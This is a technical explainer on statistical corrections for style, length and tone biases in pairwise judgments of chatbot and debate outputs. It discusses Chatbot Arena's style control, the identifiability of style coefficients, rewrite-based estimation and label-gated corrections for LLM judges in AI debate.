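Comparing the corrected ranking with tests that do not depend on votes is a partial check on the correction. *What Wins a Vote?* used seven capability benchmarks and found that the ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven than the raw ranking did. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.703, against 0.717 for the raw ranking. Correcting for length and language as well lowered the correlation to 0.635. The differences between the raw and formatting-corrected rankings are small enough to be due to chance, so the data do not show that either measures capability better.

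The lack of improvement matters because style control can change models' ranks substantially. Compar:IA's leaderboard applies it by default. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Neither model was in the comparison with the Epoch index, so that comparison doesn't test whether these changes are correct, though they may look right to someone who already expects GPT-5.3 to win.

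### Tone and loading time

In April 2025, Arena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone. Arena added emoji count as a control and had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label each chatbot's tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. It instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

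Without adjustment for other features, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. The effect of tone also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Arena again cautions that a positive tone and a good answer may go together for reasons the regression omits. If debate judges reacted as these voters did, a debater who summarized the evidence dryly would be at a disadvantage. Many of Arena's prompts are casual or creative, however, so debate judges may react differently.

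Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a rival leaderboard, controls for raw differences in token count and number of Markdown elements, and also for the difference in loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Adjusting for Markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth, because it often returned plain text.

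Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a long wait with careful thought, but concedes that unobserved confounders may explain the pattern. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second to seventh. Scale AI found that thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, so loading time may be a mediator of quality for these models, and adjusting for it may penalise the reasoning that improved their answers.

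### Style control as the default

Style control began as an optional view. In a copy of the leaderboard stored on Hugging Face in April 2025, the style-controlled rank is a second column beside the ordinary one. By late August it was probably the default for text. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, ordinary Bradley-Terry became the default for the search leaderboard on 26 August 2025 because style affects search differently from ordinary chat. This change would make little sense if ordinary Bradley-Terry had still been the default elsewhere. The changelog starts in mid-July 2025 and has no entry for the switch to style control, which may have happened before then.

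The exact features behind the 2026 text leaderboard are less clear. Arena's current copy of the 2024 post lists the original four. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* refers more generally to formatting, length and tone. Arena-Rank, the Python package that LMArena released in December 2025, can fit a Bradley-Terry model with any such features. It also includes examples from basketball and video games, so an analyst could use it for debates.

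In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases unrelated to style. It had started to include votes from ordinary chats in which the site occasionally offers a second answer. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates a coefficient for each bias and leaves both coefficients out of the models' scores.

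In July 2026, Arena also launched a leaderboard that extracts factual claims from answers and checks them. Arena considers communicating well part of a chatbot's job, so it does not think rewarding style is wrong in itself. It worries more that style will hide errors. Checking claims addresses this more directly than style control does, because a style coefficient cannot identify which attractive answers contain errors.

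### The regression for debaters

In a debate, the competitors are debaters instead of chatbots, and the regression needs two further terms:

log-odds that the first speaker wins = (β_first − β_second) + α + δ × t + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

The number α is the judge's preference for the first speaker. The variable t is +1 if the first speaker has the correct answer and −1 if the second speaker does, and δ is the advantage of defending the truth. With ten debaters and four style features, the analyst has to estimate 15 numbers: nine differences in strength, four style coefficients, α and δ.

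The second speaker can answer the first, which may win votes and also take more words. If the regression omits α, the term for speaking order, the length coefficient may include the advantage of speaking last. Scale AI's regression has a similar term, a fixed intercept. To compare two debaters, the analyst drops α after fitting so that the result doesn't depend on who spoke first.

The regression may need another term if the judge is the same model as one of the debaters. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose them.

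Chatbot Arena's regression doesn't need a term for the correct side, because both models are free to give the best answer they can. In a debate with assigned sides, a regression that omits this term, δ, will overestimate the strength of a debater who gets the correct side more often.

The omission also distorts the style coefficients. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally able, the judge is indifferent to length, and whoever defends the truth wins 70% of the time, or 0.85 in log-odds. Because the true side has more evidence, it writes the longer speech in 80% of debates. The longer speech then wins 62% of the time:

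0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Let the length feature be +1 when the first speaker writes more and −1 when the second does. A regression without the truth term gives a length coefficient of 0.49, although length has no effect on this judge. Subtracting this estimated effect lowers the honest debater's chance of winning from 70% to 59% when she writes more and raises it to 79% when she writes less. This over-correction lowers her average to 63%. With the truth term, the regression gives δ = 0.85 and a length coefficient of zero, because the honest debater wins 70% of the time whether her speech is longer or shorter.

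The regression can separate the effect of truth from the effect of length only because the honest debater sometimes writes less. If the honest debater always spoke first, the regression could not separate truth from speaking order, so each pair should debate in both orders and with both assignments of sides.

Using a single δ also assumes that the truth helps every debater equally, but some debaters may be much better than others at defending falsehoods. The analyst can estimate a separate δ for each debater, but this takes more data. Giving every argument its own strength would create the identification problem that Xu and colleagues prove.

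### Using the fitted model on a new question

Fitting δ requires an answer key, which people who use debate for supervision do not have. An analyst can estimate the coefficients on questions with known answers and apply them to new questions if the judge reacts to style the same way on both.

The analyst cannot subtract the style term from a single vote on a new debate, but can use Bayes' rule to ask how likely the winner is to be right. If the debaters are equally strong, order has no effect, and each side was equally likely to be right beforehand:

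P(winner is right) = logistic(δ + s) ÷ [logistic(δ + s) + logistic(−δ + s)]

Here s is the advantage the winner got from style. A win despite a style disadvantage is stronger evidence that the winner is right. For example, suppose δ = 0.85 and the judge rewards length. If the speeches are equally long, s = 0 and the winner is right with probability 70%. The probability falls to 62% if the winner's speech was longer and this made s = 1.0, and rises to 77% if it was shorter and this made s = −1.0.

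The calculation assumes that length on its own carries no information about who is right. If honest debaters usually write more, as in the example of Alice and Bob, a longer speech is some evidence that its author is right, and the analyst has to start from unequal odds.

### Applications to debate so far

A brief search found no study that has fitted a Bradley-Terry model with style terms to transcripts of AI debates. The nearest result is for human debaters. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) analysed 118 Oxford-style debates in which the audience decided the winner. Its model combines linguistic features with an estimate of how persuasive each topic within the debate is. It predicted 74% of the winners, about nine more debates than the 66% predicted from linguistic features alone. The winning sides tended to use stronger arguments. This supports including both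 content and style in a model of debate, but the study does not estimate what the verdict would have been if both sides had argued in the same style.

The method is also hard to apply to debates because it needs many verdicts. For a standardised feature in fairly even contests, the margin of error of a style coefficient is roughly 3.9 divided by the square root of the number of verdicts. With 118 debates, it is 0.36, which is larger than Arena's length coefficient of 0.249. Distinguishing a coefficient of 0.249 from zero takes about 250 debates, and distinguishing one of 0.019, Arena's coefficient for bold text, takes more than 40,000. These figures assume that the features are unrelated, and features that overlap, such as length and lists, require more debates.

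## Why verdicts alone may not separate quality from style

Chatbot Arena estimates its length coefficient from models that each write thousands of answers. An analyst ranking individual arguments has to give each one its own strength parameter. Xu and colleagues prove that the same regression then cannot separate quality from style.

### The proof

In their model, each text i has a quality θ_i and a style feature x_i. In their main experiments, x_i is 1 for an elaborate text and 0 for a terse one. When the judge sees text a first and text b second:

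log-odds that a wins = (θ_a − θ_b) + c × (x_a − x_b) + α

As before, c is the style coefficient and α is the judge's preference for the first text. Now choose any number k, add k × x_i to the quality of every text, and subtract k from the style coefficient:

(θ_a + k·x_a) − (θ_b + k·x_b) + (c − k) × (x_a − x_b) + α

The quality terms gain k × (x_a − x_b) and the style term loses the same amount, so the total does not change. This is true of every pair, so each possible verdict has the same probability under both versions of the model. The recorded verdicts therefore provide no evidence for one version over the other.

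Suppose an elaborate argument has an apparent quality of 1.0 and a terse one has 0.5, where apparent quality is θ + c × x. Leaving aside the order of the texts, each row below fits the verdicts equally well:

| Style coefficient | Quality of elaborate argument | Quality of terse argument | Better argument | Elaborate argument wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Elaborate | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither | 62% |
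| 1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Terse | 62% |

Comparing both arguments with a third does not help, because the third argument has an unknown quality of its own.

The analyst can estimate α, the preference for the first text, by showing the same two texts in both orders. If the elaborate argument wins 71% of the time when it comes first and 52% when it comes second, its log-odds of winning are 0.9 and 0.1. Their average, 0.5, is its lead in apparent quality, and half their difference, 0.4, is α. The analyst cannot isolate a preference for style this way, because an elaborate text is elaborate in every comparison.

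The proof assumes that the style term is a difference between two fixed numbers, one for each text. AlpacaEval's length term doesn't have this form because it applies a tanh to the difference in length. Suppose its length coefficient is 1.0, Alice's speech is one standard deviation longer than Bob's, and Bob's is one standard deviation longer than Carol's. Length then adds 0.76 to the longer speech's log-odds of winning in each of those two comparisons. It adds only 0.96 when Alice meets Carol, whereas a difference of fixed numbers would add 1.52. An analyst could in principle estimate the coefficient from such shortfalls. But a judge's log-odds may not be additive for other reasons, so the estimate would depend heavily on assuming the right curve.

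Statisticians have long known that if every unit in a study has its own free effect, they cannot estimate the effect of a property that never changes within a unit. Xu and colleagues do not claim that this mathematics is new. They object that people who correct model judges report the coefficient for such a property as if they had measured it.

### What the prior chooses

Software still returns a single coefficient if the analyst supplies a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing any verdicts. Xu and colleagues use bell curves centred on zero for the qualities and for the style coefficient. These penalise large values, so the software picks the split with the smallest total penalty. If the verdicts have already settled each text's apparent quality, μ_i, the chosen coefficient is:

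c = λN × Cov(μ, x) ÷ (λN × Var(x) + 1/τ²)

N is the number of texts, λ is the strength of the penalty on quality, and τ is the width of the prior for the coefficient. Cov(μ, x) is the covariance of apparent quality and the style feature, which is positive if elaborate texts tend to do better. Var(x) is the variance of the style feature.

For the two arguments above, N × Cov is 0.25 and N × Var is 0.5. With λ = 1, the result depends on τ:

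| Width of the prior, τ | Chosen coefficient | Elaborate argument's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3.2 (the paper's main setting) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Given the same verdicts, a wide prior attributes nearly all of the elaborate argument's lead to style, and a narrow prior attributes nearly all of it to quality. Learning τ from the data does not solve the problem, because each value of τ is another assumption about the split. When Xu and colleagues tried learning τ, the results did not consistently improve.

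In a larger pool, a wide prior sets the coefficient to the difference in average apparent quality between the elaborate and terse texts. After the correction, the two groups have the same average quality, so using this prior amounts to assuming that quality and style are uncorrelated.

When the assumption is false, the error is easy to calculate. Suppose the judge adds 1.0 for elaboration and the elaborate arguments in the pool really are better by 0.6 on average. The analysis then subtracts 1.6, over-correcting by 0.6. If the elaborate arguments are worse by 0.6, the analysis subtracts only 0.4, leaving a bias of 0.6. Both cases are plausible in debate.

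The correction can still help if the correlation is weak, because removing a strong bias may outweigh the loss of some real quality. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the benefit shrank as the correlation rose, and the correction became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on how biased the judge was and how many texts were in the pool. The dependence on the correlation also explains why the correction helped on one benchmark with human judgements and hurt on another. In simulation, correcting an unbiased judge also reduced the share of the five best texts that the analysis found from 86% to 79%.

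A different assumption gives a different split between quality and style. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) studies the same model for ranking things such as universities and sports teams. To make the model solvable, it assumes that the part of each score the measured features do not explain is uncorrelated with those features. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) instead assumes that the features fully explain the scores of most items.

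Suppose three terse arguments each have an apparent quality of 0, and three elaborate ones have 1, 1 and 4. Under the first assumption, the style coefficient is 2, the average gap between the groups. Subtracting it leaves the elaborate arguments with qualities of −1, −1 and 2, so two of them rank below the terse ones. If we instead assume that only one argument has a nonzero quality after the adjustment, the coefficient is 1, and those two tie with the terse ones.

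The choice of split matters less for predicting who will win, because a team's total score is the same either way. But style adjustment discards the part of the score that the features explain, so the adjusted ranking depends on which split the analyst chooses.

### Measuring the evidence in nats

Statisticians compare two versions of a model by calculating how probable the recorded data are under each. They usually take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is measured in nats. A difference of 1 nat means that the data are about 2.7 times as probable under one version as under the other, and 3 nats means about 20 times. If the difference is 0, the data favor neither version.

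Xu and colleagues measured how much evidence the verdicts provided about the style coefficient. They fixed the coefficient at nine values within 1.0 of their estimate on either side, and for each value found the qualities and order preference that best fit the verdicts. Their measure of the evidence is the difference, in nats, between the best and worst of the nine fits.

They did this for 48 pools of texts, using four open-weight judges. The largest pools had about 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. When every text had its own quality, the evidence was 0.0000 nats in all 48 pools.

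An analyst who changes the style coefficient must also refit the qualities. Suppose the elaborate argument wins 62 of 100 readings. If the analyst keeps the qualities at 1.0 and 0.5 but raises the style coefficient from 0 to 1, the model predicts an 82% win rate, and the fit worsens by about 11 nats. The fit recovers fully once the elaborate argument's quality can fall to 0, so the 11 nats are not evidence against a coefficient of 1. Xu and colleagues mistakenly held the qualities fixed in an earlier version of their test.

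### Rendering the same content twice

The way out is to give the judge two versions of the same content, which Xu and colleagues call a paired rendering design. If the two versions are equally good, their qualities cancel:

log-odds that the elaborate version wins, when shown first = c + α

Showing the versions in both orders separates c from α. Suppose an analyst writes terse and elaborate versions of several arguments, and the judge picks the elaborate version 73% of the time, averaged over both orders on the log-odds scale. The style coefficient is then 1.0. Subtracting it from the elaborate argument's lead of 0.5 in the earlier example leaves a deficit of 0.5, so the terse argument is better. If the judge had no preference between versions, the coefficient would be 0 and the elaborate argument would be better.

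In the experiment, each text's content was a list of six statements about the Moon, some true and some false. Its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. The terse version of each list gave only the statements, and the elaborate version added to each statement a clause that sounded authoritative but gave no information. The judge compared every pair of texts in both orders.

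Xu and colleagues then analysed the same verdicts twice, once with a separate quality for each version and once with a single quality shared by both versions of the same content.

| Contents in the pool | 8 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 16 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Comparisons | 240 | 870 | 2,450 | 6,320 |
| Evidence with separate qualities (nats) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Evidence with shared qualities (nats) | 10.8 | 30.8 | 75.3 | 172.7 |

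Even with only eight contents, the verdicts are about 50,000 times as probable under the best value of the coefficient as under the worst, a difference of 10.8 nats. The additional evidence comes entirely from specifying in the model which texts have the same content. Pairing therefore also assumes that the two versions are equally good, which is true here by construction because the added clauses have no content.

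The prior still influences the coefficient somewhat. With 40 contents, a weak penalty on quality kept the coefficient within 0.09 on average of the estimate without a prior. The paper's usual penalty moved it by 0.30, and one five times as strong moved it by 0.66. But this is ordinary shrinkage, which an analyst can reduce by weakening the penalty or collecting more data.

If the judge rewards style equally in all arguments, the analyst can rewrite only some of them in a different style, estimate the style coefficient by comparing the two versions, and apply it to the rest.

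Paired versions can also test a judge. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses pairs of answers that have the same substance but differ in citation-like presentation, so the right verdict is a tie. A judge that called every pair a tie would pass this test, so the paper also includes pairs in which both final answers are correct but one has more complete support, to check that the judge still detects real differences.

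### When rewriting changes more than style

Researchers usually have a language model rewrite real arguments, because clauses can't simply be removed from them. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that such rewrites change more than the instruction asks for. When GPT-4o was asked to change one property of a film review, it also corrected typos. If a judge rates text with typos lower, comparing the original with the rewrite attributes the effect of those corrections to the requested change.

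Their solution is to rewrite twice. To measure the effect of length on a short argument, an analyst would:

1. ask the model to make the argument longer and change nothing else;
2. ask it to make the result shorter again;
3. compare the judge's ratings of the two rewrites and ignore the original;
4. average the difference over many arguments.

If the model corrects typing errors in the first rewrite, the second rewrite won't contain them either, so they do not affect the comparison. Long originals go through the same steps in reverse. Reber and colleagues apply the method to reward models, which give each text a score, but note that it extends to judges that compare two texts.

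One test of the double-rewrite method used a property that should not matter, whether a review starts with a vowel. Typing errors were added only to the reviews that did. In one example, 30% of the words had errors, and the reward model scored the original at −7.6. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant, and the second, which started with a vowel again, both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. As the errors became more frequent, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero and the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

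The difference can be large for length too. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134, the longer rewrite 0.174 and the second, shorter rewrite 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 points with a single rewrite, but only 0.010 with the double rewrite. They suggest that much of the length bias reported for reward models may come from comparisons that didn't isolate length. Their evidence is from 2024 reward models, so it may not apply to how today's judges respond to long arguments.

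The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. It also assumes that their effect on the score adds to the effects of the target property and the content, without interacting with either.

The first assumption is doubtful when the property is argument length. A model that lengthens a speech may add a new supporting reason, and one that shortens it may drop a refutation. The longer version then has more substance, and rewriting twice does not remove the difference. An analyst comparing debate speeches would have to check that both versions make the same claims and cite the same evidence.

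Even a clean estimate of the judge's reaction to style does not show whether the reaction is a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses double rewriting to build pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as the amount of jargon. It then compares reward models' preferences with human preferences on 100 pairs per feature. For debate, the human raters would need to know the subject, or they might share the judge's bias.

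### Why the proof does not apply to leaderboards

A leaderboard gives each model one strength, but the model writes answers of different lengths. If the length coefficient fell by k per word, the model's strength would have to rise by 100k to offset the change for a 100-word answer and by 300k for a 300-word answer. A single strength cannot rise by both amounts, so the verdicts carry information about the coefficient.

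For example, suppose an honest debater beats her rival 60% of the time when their speeches are equally long, but only 35% of the time when his is one standard deviation longer. Her log-odds of winning are 0.4 and −0.6. The model then estimates that her strength is 0.4 above his and that the effect of length is 1.0 per standard deviation. In the smallest example, we could not estimate these two numbers separately from a single win rate of 35%.

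This reasoning assumes that the rival argues equally well in both groups of debates. If he writes more when he has a better case, some of the 1.0 is due to quality. In general, the estimated coefficient combines the effect of length itself on the verdict with the effect of any extra quality that comes with extra length in the same competitor's texts.

*What Wins a Vote?* notes that giving every model its own strength accounts for stable differences between models. If a good model always writes long answers, its strength, rather than the length coefficient, captures its quality. But a model's answers may also be better on the prompts where it writes more, as with the worked steps that Li and colleagues describe. A single strength per model can't account for that variation, and collecting more votes would not remove the resulting bias.

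Even without this problem, an identified coefficient can be imprecise. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits Chatbot Arena's style-control model to its own votes, reports two length coefficients, 0.169 and 0.394. The interval around the first runs from −0.036 to 0.370, so length may have had no effect there. More votes would narrow that interval, whereas in the pools of Xu and colleagues more verdicts on the same texts added nothing. (The paper also dates Chatbot Arena's adoption of style control as its default view to May 2025.)

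### Ranking arguments and ranking debaters

The proof applies to the corpus used in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. Each argument has its own strength, estimated from about 22 of the 13,952 comparisons. If an analyst added a term for each argument's word count, the comparisons would contain no information about that term's coefficient. Any correction would come from a prior or a similar assumption, even with ten times as many comparisons. The analyst could instead rewrite some arguments in a second style or obtain trusted labels, which Xu and colleagues use to decide whether to apply a correction at all.

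Studies that rank debaters are like leaderboards. Khan and colleagues turn each debater's win rates into a single skill rating for both sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) fits a similar model to four debaters that all debate one another. Either study could add a length term to its model because each debater gives many speeches.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* states the assumption behind such rankings, which is that debaters perform consistently across all questions. The length coefficient depends on the same assumption, and there is evidence against it:

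- Khan and colleagues also rate each debater separately on correct and incorrect answers. Debaters are more persuasive when defending the correct one, and the advantage is larger for the more persuasive debaters.
- As its title indicates, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* finds that debaters do better when they argue for what they believe.
- *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) finds that debaters differ more in persuasiveness on extractive tasks, where the answer is in a passage that the judge cannot see, than on tasks without such a passage.

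If a debater writes more in the situations where it argues better, the estimated effect of length will include some of that skill. Giving each debater a separate strength for each side removes one source of this error. The analyst could further divide these strengths by belief and type of task, but every division leaves fewer speeches to compare within each group. If every speech has its own strength, length no longer varies within any group, and the proof applies again.

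| What has its own strength | Source of the length coefficient | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Each argument | The prior | Longer arguments in the pool are no better on average |
| Each content, in two versions | Verdicts on the two versions | Rewriting does not change the quality |
| Each debater | Variation among a debater's speeches | A debater's longer speeches are no better than its shorter ones |
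| Each debater on each side | Variation among its speeches for that side | The same, among speeches for that side |

An analyst could combine the two approaches by estimating the length coefficient from rewritten speeches, fixing it at that value in the regression, and then estimating the debaters' strengths from the original debates. The coefficient would then not depend on whether debaters write more when they have a better case.

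Speeches in a debate are harder to rewrite than separate arguments because the opponent answers them. If Alice's shortened speech no longer contains the sentence that Bob quotes in his reply, Bob looks careless, and Alice may gain votes for a reason unrelated to length. Rerunning the rest of the debate would avoid this, but Bob might then reply differently, and the change in the verdict would include the effect of his new reply. Rewriting only the last speech avoids both problems, though a judge may react differently to length at the end of a debate than at the beginning.

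## Testing a length correction against known correct answers

Trusted labels can show whether a length correction works when the judge's verdicts alone cannot. An analyst runs the judge on pairs in which the better text is already known, then counts how often the verdicts match the labels before and after the correction. Xu and colleagues did this with several collections of texts and found that the correction helped on some and hurt on others.

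### Opposite results on different data

One of the largest gains came on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers in which human annotators marked the one that follows the instruction better. Some of its subsets are adversarial, meaning the worse answer looks more attractive. GPT-4o-mini judged all 419 pairs in both orders. In the adversarial subset Neighbor, the longer answer was right in 13% of pairs, but the judge preferred it in 40%. In the ordinary subset, Natural, the longer answer was right in 56% of pairs and the judge preferred it in 55%.

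Two other collections gave the opposite result. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human quality scores, and Nectar contains seven answers to each prompt, ranked by GPT-4. For both, Xu and colleagues measured recall, the share of the truly best texts that the analysis puts at the top.

| Data | Source of the labels | Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
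| LLMBar, Neighbor | Human annotators | Agreement | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual (adversarial) | Human annotators | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural | Human annotators | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Lists of statements about the Moon | Number of true statements | Recall | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| SummEval | Human scores | Recall | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 ranking | Recall | 0.58 | 0.52 |

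The rows do not all use the same procedure. On LLMBar, a logistic regression predicted the human label from the judge's preference and the differences in length and formatting. It was fitted to four fifths of the labelled pairs at a time and predicted the rest, so the labels determined how much weight length received. On the other collections, the correction used no labels, and a prior set the split between quality and style. A regression fitted to labels on SummEval could have learned that longer summaries tend to be better and preserved their advantage.

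The lists about the Moon are a fairer comparison with SummEval and Nectar, because the correction used no labels on any of the three. It worked on the lists because Xu and colleagues had assigned elaboration independently of quality. The 0.61 and 0.85 are averages over five judges that favoured elaborate texts.

The gain on Neighbor is also less impressive than it looks. The corrected judge matched the labels 86% of the time, but a rule that always picked the shorter answer would match them about 87% of the time without considering the content, because the longer answer was right in only 13% of pairs.

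The loss on Nectar may partly come from the labels, because GPT-4's ranking rewards detail and so may share the judge's bias. Chatbot Arena's voters may also share it when their votes are used as a standard for AlpacaEval. SummEval's human scores are probably better evidence that the correction does harm, although human raters may also favour length.

### Where the correction starts to do harm

The crossing point is the correlation between quality and style above which the correction increases the error. A correction with a wide prior subtracts any real lead in quality along with the judge's bonus for style, so it increases the error when the lead is larger than the bonus. If the bonus is 1.0, the correction reduces the error from 1.0 to 0.3 when the real lead is 0.3, but raises it to 1.5 when the lead is 1.5.

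By this reasoning, a correction can tolerate more real correlation when the judge is more biased. The simulations by Xu and colleagues agree. They changed one setting at a time from a baseline with a bias of 1 and 30 texts:

| Setting | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| Bias of 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Bias of 1 (baseline) | 0.50 |
| Bias of 2 | 0.55 |
| Bias of 3 | 0.60 |
| 15 texts | 0.22 |
| 60 texts | 0.52 |

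Changing the priors had much less effect, keeping the crossing point between 0.45 and 0.51. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these numbers as a threshold on a new task. An analyst would also need labels to estimate the correlation, and with labels it is simpler to test the correction itself.

### A few labels as a switch

Xu and colleagues propose such a test, which they call a gate. The analyst obtains trusted labels for a few pairs from people or a stronger judge. The gate applies the correction only if the corrected model agrees with these labels at least as well as the uncorrected one.

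They tested the gate on pools where elaboration was unrelated to quality, so the correction should be on, and on 60 pools where elaboration tracked quality, so the correction should be off. For each pool and each number of labels, they drew 100 different sets of labelled pairs.

| Number of labels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction switched on where it helps | 22% | 34% | 49% | 59% | 51% |
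| Wrongly switched on, out of 6,000 decisions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the share of pools with such an error | 11.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Recall where the correction helps | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The 6% bound is based on the number of pools because the 100 draws from one pool are not independent. If the gate failed in 6% of such pools, 60 pools without a failure would happen only about one time in 40. The true rate may be much lower, but 60 pools are too few to show that.

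The gate avoids harm but misses many useful corrections. Even with 40 labels, it left the correction off in 41% of the cases where correcting would have helped. Recall was 0.76, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always on.

Forty labels cover 9% of the pairs in a pool of 30 texts. Buying them from a strong judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as having the cheap judge compare the texts. If the same decision applies to 100 pools, the labels add only about 10% to the cost, assuming the relation between style and quality is the same across those pools. In debate, an analyst could obtain labels from questions with known answers, but a decision based on physics questions might be wrong for legal ones. A stronger judge is a risky source of labels for debates because it may share the cheap judge's bias toward elaborate arguments.

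### Accuracy when the longer text is right and when it is wrong

Overall accuracy can hide a strong bias. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They had GPT-4o, without access to the image, mark which answer in each pair was more informative, meaning that it had more explanation, facts or examples. They then computed the judges' accuracy separately for pairs in which human annotators preferred the more informative answer and pairs in which the annotators preferred the other.

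GPT-4o judged 85.3% of pairs correctly when the more informative answer was the better one, and 26.3% when it was the worse one. Its overall accuracy of 66.5% looked acceptable because the more informative answer was better in 68% of the pairs. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two groups, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, slightly better than chance. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 59.0 points between the two groups when pairs were split by informativeness, and by 32.9 points when they were split by length.

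Even an unbiased judge could show such a gap. When the longer argument is right, it may contain more evidence and be easier to recognise as right, so the gap does not measure bias alone.

The split also shows how a length correction affects accuracy in a debate. Suppose that defending the truth adds 0.85 to a debater's log-odds and that writing the longer speech adds 1.0. A correction removes exactly the 1.0. The table gives the share of votes for the correct side:

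| | Longer speech is right | Shorter speech is right | Average if the longer is right in 50% of debates | Average if the longer is right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 86% | 46% | 66% | 78% |
| After correction | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The correction measures the judge's bias toward longer speeches perfectly, but it lowers accuracy if the longer speech is right in 80% of debates, because the bias then usually favours the correct answer. In this example, the correction improves accuracy only if the longer speech is right in fewer than about 59% of debates. Above that rate, an analyst would do better to treat length as evidence by using prior odds in Bayes' rule that favour the longer speech.

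Changing how the judge works can improve accuracy in both groups, whereas removing a bonus for length always raises it in one group and lowers it in the other. Zou and colleagues had the judge correct errors in both answers, merge the results into a single reference, and compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 90.1% in the easy group and from 26.3% to 45.3% in the hard one. When the judge instead wrote its own reference answer, accuracy rose to 31.8% in the hard group but fell to 80.7% in the easy one, because the judge rejected correct details that its reference did not mention.

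### Pairs with similar length or style

Another check uses pairs whose texts hardly differ in style, which leaves little to adjust. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's informativeness gap fell from 59.0 points to 44.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Most of the preference for informative answers therefore remained. If two debaters each write 200 words, the one who invents precise dates and names might still have an advantage that is not reflected in their word counts.

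In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) control for style by taking both answers in each pair from the same model, GPT-4o. They sampled several answers to each of many hard questions, checked them against the answer key, and kept questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This gave 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The answers in each pair should be similar in style, but wrong answers could still tend to be longer. An analyst who uses the benchmark to test for length bias should first compare the lengths of the correct and incorrect answers.

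Tan and colleagues present each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, while one that always picked the longer answer would score about 50% if length were unrelated to correctness. GPT-4o scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% when prompted to write its own answer first. The 51% score could therefore come from consistently preferring some irrelevant feature.

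It could also reflect a lack of ability. When Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o solve the problems itself, it got 55% right, close to its accuracy as a judge. No style adjustment can help a judge that lacks the ability to identify the sound argument. Models that reason before answering did better, and o3-mini reached 81%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges.

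When one model writes both texts in a pair, that model can have trouble judging them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on pairs written by GPT-4o but only 45% on pairs it had written itself. Debate experiments that use one model as both debaters and judge may have the same problem.

### Separate error rates for short and long texts

An analyst who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its average without estimating a style coefficient. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts or rejects single answers, much as the judge of Kenton and colleagues decides whether Alice's solution is correct. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Both come from a set of answers with trusted labels. Then:

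true share correct = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 60% of answers, the implied share of correct answers is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%.

Lee and colleagues use one pair of error rates for all answers. A natural extension is to estimate them separately for short and long texts. Suppose labels give these values:

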